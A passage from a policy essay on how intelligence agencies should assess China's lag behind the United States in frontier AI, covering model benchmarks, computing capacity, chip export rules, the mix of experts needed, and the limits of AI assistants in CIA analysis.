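AI differs from the wartime cases in two important ways. First, the British rocket experts had no rocket to examine, whereas an American researcher who doubts claims about a released Chinese model can run it the same day. Jones's warning therefore applies mainly to unreleased models and to claims about how a company trained its model or what it spent. Second, British radar scientists had little to gain from a wrong estimate of German radar, but an AI company can gain from an error in either direction. Describing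 China as close behind strengthens the company's case against regulation, while describing it as far behind reassures investors, so an analyst cannot correct for the company's bias without knowing which way it points.

Scientists who assess their own company's model have better evidence than anyone else and a more obvious interest in the result. Zelikow and colleagues asked only that government testers be able to judge the quality of the companies' costly evaluations, and did not think the testers could or should repeat them all. Jones similarly wanted scientists who could weigh an expert's opinion without being bound by it. Vinh Nguyen, who used to run the NSA's data science for operations, went further. In an essay with Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he welcomed the move to bring evaluation inside the security agencies, because the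 government depends on technology it "cannot replicate".

### One question: how far behind is China?

A President who asks how far China trails the United States at the frontier of AI is asking at least five questions, and no one profession can answer all of them.

| Part of the question | Who can answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How good are China's released models? | Engineers who test models | The models themselves |
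| How much computing can Chinese companies use? | Chip and data-centre engineers, economists | Chip output, power supply, photographs of sites, rentals abroad |
| Will American controls slow them down? | Economists, export lawyers, China analysts | Licences, company statements, evidence of smuggling |
| What are Chinese leaders and companies trying to build? | China analysts | Policy papers, funding, speeches |
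| What are they holding back? | Collectors, with engineers to interpret | Agents and intercepts |

Published estimates of the gap between released American and Chinese models ranged from three to eight months in 2026. The Cipher Brief's article on the AI race reported three to six months and cited an estimate of about seven from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI gave the longest estimate, eight months. The range may reflect different benchmarks as much as real disagreement, because Chinese models have done better at mathematics than at hacking.

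These gaps also depend on when they are measured. A Chinese model is closest to the frontier on the day of its release, and American models then pull ahead until the company's next release. If the gap is g months on release day and the company releases a major model every T months, the gap grows to g + T just before the next release. It averages g + T/2 if American models improve steadily. With an eight-month gap on release day and a release every six months, the gap grows to 14 months and averages 11.

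The American government tried to lengthen that cycle with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires suppliers to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting time on Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot AI expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely.

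With T at 12 months, Moonshot's gap would grow to 20 months just before its next release and average 14. That assumes its new models would still be only eight months behind on release day, which is doubtful for a company with less computing power. But other Chinese companies release models in between, so China's overall gap would be smaller than Moonshot's.

An engineer can do that arithmetic but cannot say whether to believe Moonshot. A company in its position might exaggerate the damage to get chips from the Chinese government, or play it down for investors. A China analyst would know more about both audiences. An economist or export lawyer would ask how many rented data centres would get licences and how many would find a way round the rule. The engineers would then have to judge how well Huawei's chips could replace the lost ones.

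Computing capacity is just as easy to misread. On 6 November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months on all of Horinger.

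Epoch compared two sites, not two countries, so its comparison doesn't show that China is 14 months behind or has a fourteenth of America's computing. Chinese companies may train across several sites, rent computers abroad and find methods that need less computing. To compare the countries, engineers would have to work out how much speed is lost when a training run is split between sites, and economists would have to add up each country's sites.

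Even that total would not show how well China uses its chips. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes heavy state support, including an $8.2 billion investment fund for AI start-ups and a national network to pool computing, but also inefficient allocation of chips among companies. Shortages make companies choose between better models now and independence from American suppliers later. RAND also found that Chinese leaders care more about AI in factories, health care and farming than about a race to human-level AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers competing on measures other than frontier capability. A China analyst might therefore tell the President that Chinese leaders are more anxious to close other gaps than the one he asked about.

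Each of the four arrangements would probably lead to some mistakes. An AI specialist in the CIA's China centre would hear the economists and political analysts argue every day, so he would be well placed to see what the question left out. But he would be the only person there working with the technical figures, so nobody near him would notice if he treated the Horinger figure as a comparison of countries, or used last year's rule of thumb for how much computing a model needs.

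A separate testing unit would produce the most reliable figure for released models, and readers would tend to treat that figure as a complete assessment. WINPAC made a similar mistake when it assessed Curveball's claims about germ laboratories by checking the parts it knew how to check. It also matters which department the unit belongs to. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which writes the chip rules and so has an interest in evidence that they work.

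A committee that heard from all the agencies might agree on "three to eight months". That range would look like uncertainty but would mix figures that measured different things. The NSA might also have an intercept about a hidden model that it could not show to every member. If the agencies then voted, as they did on Iraq's aluminium tubes, the votes of members who had seen the intercept would count no more than the votes of those who had not.

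Outside experts would have the most current technical knowledge and could publish their reasoning for others to challenge. But they would know little about models China had kept secret, and some would work for companies that compete with Moonshot or sell chips to its suppliers.

The parts of this question depend heavily on one another. The effect of the chip rule depends on Huawei's output, which also affects how the state divides its chips and therefore how soon the next model appears. Under Allen's rule, this interdependence is a reason to put the engineers, economists and China analysts in one room while they draft. The testers could return to their own unit a few weeks later, before their knowledge became outdated.

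### Do AI assistants make up for missing specialists?

The CIA may be hoping to need fewer such meetings. In April 2026 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced the first intelligence report that AI had written without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) had reported that some managers banned or severely limited generative AI, partly because they doubted that it added much to the work of highly trained experts. The paper argued that future systems would transform the work. AI models have since found new mathematics with consequences for encryption, so a lack of technical knowledge is no longer the best reason to doubt them.

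An AI assistant can help general analysts notice that a problem has a technical side, something the Intelligence Science Board doubted they would notice. A political analyst reading about Horinger could ask what 7 per cent means and learn in seconds that the figure compares two sites. Given the right documents, an assistant could also have matched Iraq's tubes to the rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996. An assistant that searched every agency's files might have found the Energy Department's paper on that rocket for the Army's analysts.

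But the software would have needed permission to search those files. In 2002 MI6 did not show Brian Jones's weapons experts a crucial report, to protect its source, and it would presumably have kept the report from their software too. Knowledge of fermenters would not have exposed Curveball either, because his design worked. The analysts needed a reason to doubt him, and a colleague in the operations branch had offered them one.

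AI assistants can also hide a gap in a team's expertise. In 1955, a historian who could not judge a claim about uranium usually knew that they couldn't, and had to leave a blank or telephone OSI. A historian today can use an assistant to produce a fluent technical paragraph without consulting anyone. The paragraph will often be right, but the manager can no longer tell from the draft that no specialist has seen it.

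Another writer in The Cipher Brief described a related delay, in which an analyst may get machine-made correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to check the sources and approve the text. Ellis left open how to source and validate AI-assisted analysis and how much confidence to place in it. If assistants triple the number of drafts that contain technical claims and the number of specialists stays the same, each draft gets a third as much of the specialists' attention as before.

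Some CIA staff would remove the waits between stages. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), published in the agency's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. Under the old procedure, a specialist could object to a draft before it reached its readers, so a continuous process would need some other point at which an expert could stop a mistaken claim.

Better records might give specialists another way to check analysts' work. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes that AI tools record each step of an analyst's work, including the alternatives considered and the weaknesses of the sources, in a log that others can search and audit. A small technical unit could then look for the step where a China team misread a chip figure, instead of reading every finished paper. That would make it easier to combine a central unit with generalists spread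 across the agency, provided that someone competent reads the log.

Two agencies that rely on the same model are also likely to get some of the same questions wrong, and their agreement will look as reassuring as if they had worked separately. The President's June order for agencies to bring in models from several companies may reduce this risk, though the companies train on much of the same public text.

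When the subject is AI, an analyst's supplier may have an interest in the assessment. An analyst comparing an American model with a Chinese one may use an assistant built by the American model's developer. Jones would have treated that assistant's answer as he treated the British radar expert's opinion, as evidence from an interested source. It would be sensible at least to ask a rival company's model the same question.

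A service could test how far AI assistants can replace specialists by giving both the same old cases and comparing their answers with what turned out to be true. Famous cases would be useless, because the assistants' training data probably includes the facts that the SS-8 was small and that Iraq's tubes were for rockets. The test would need cases that the agencies have never made public, and judges who know the answers.
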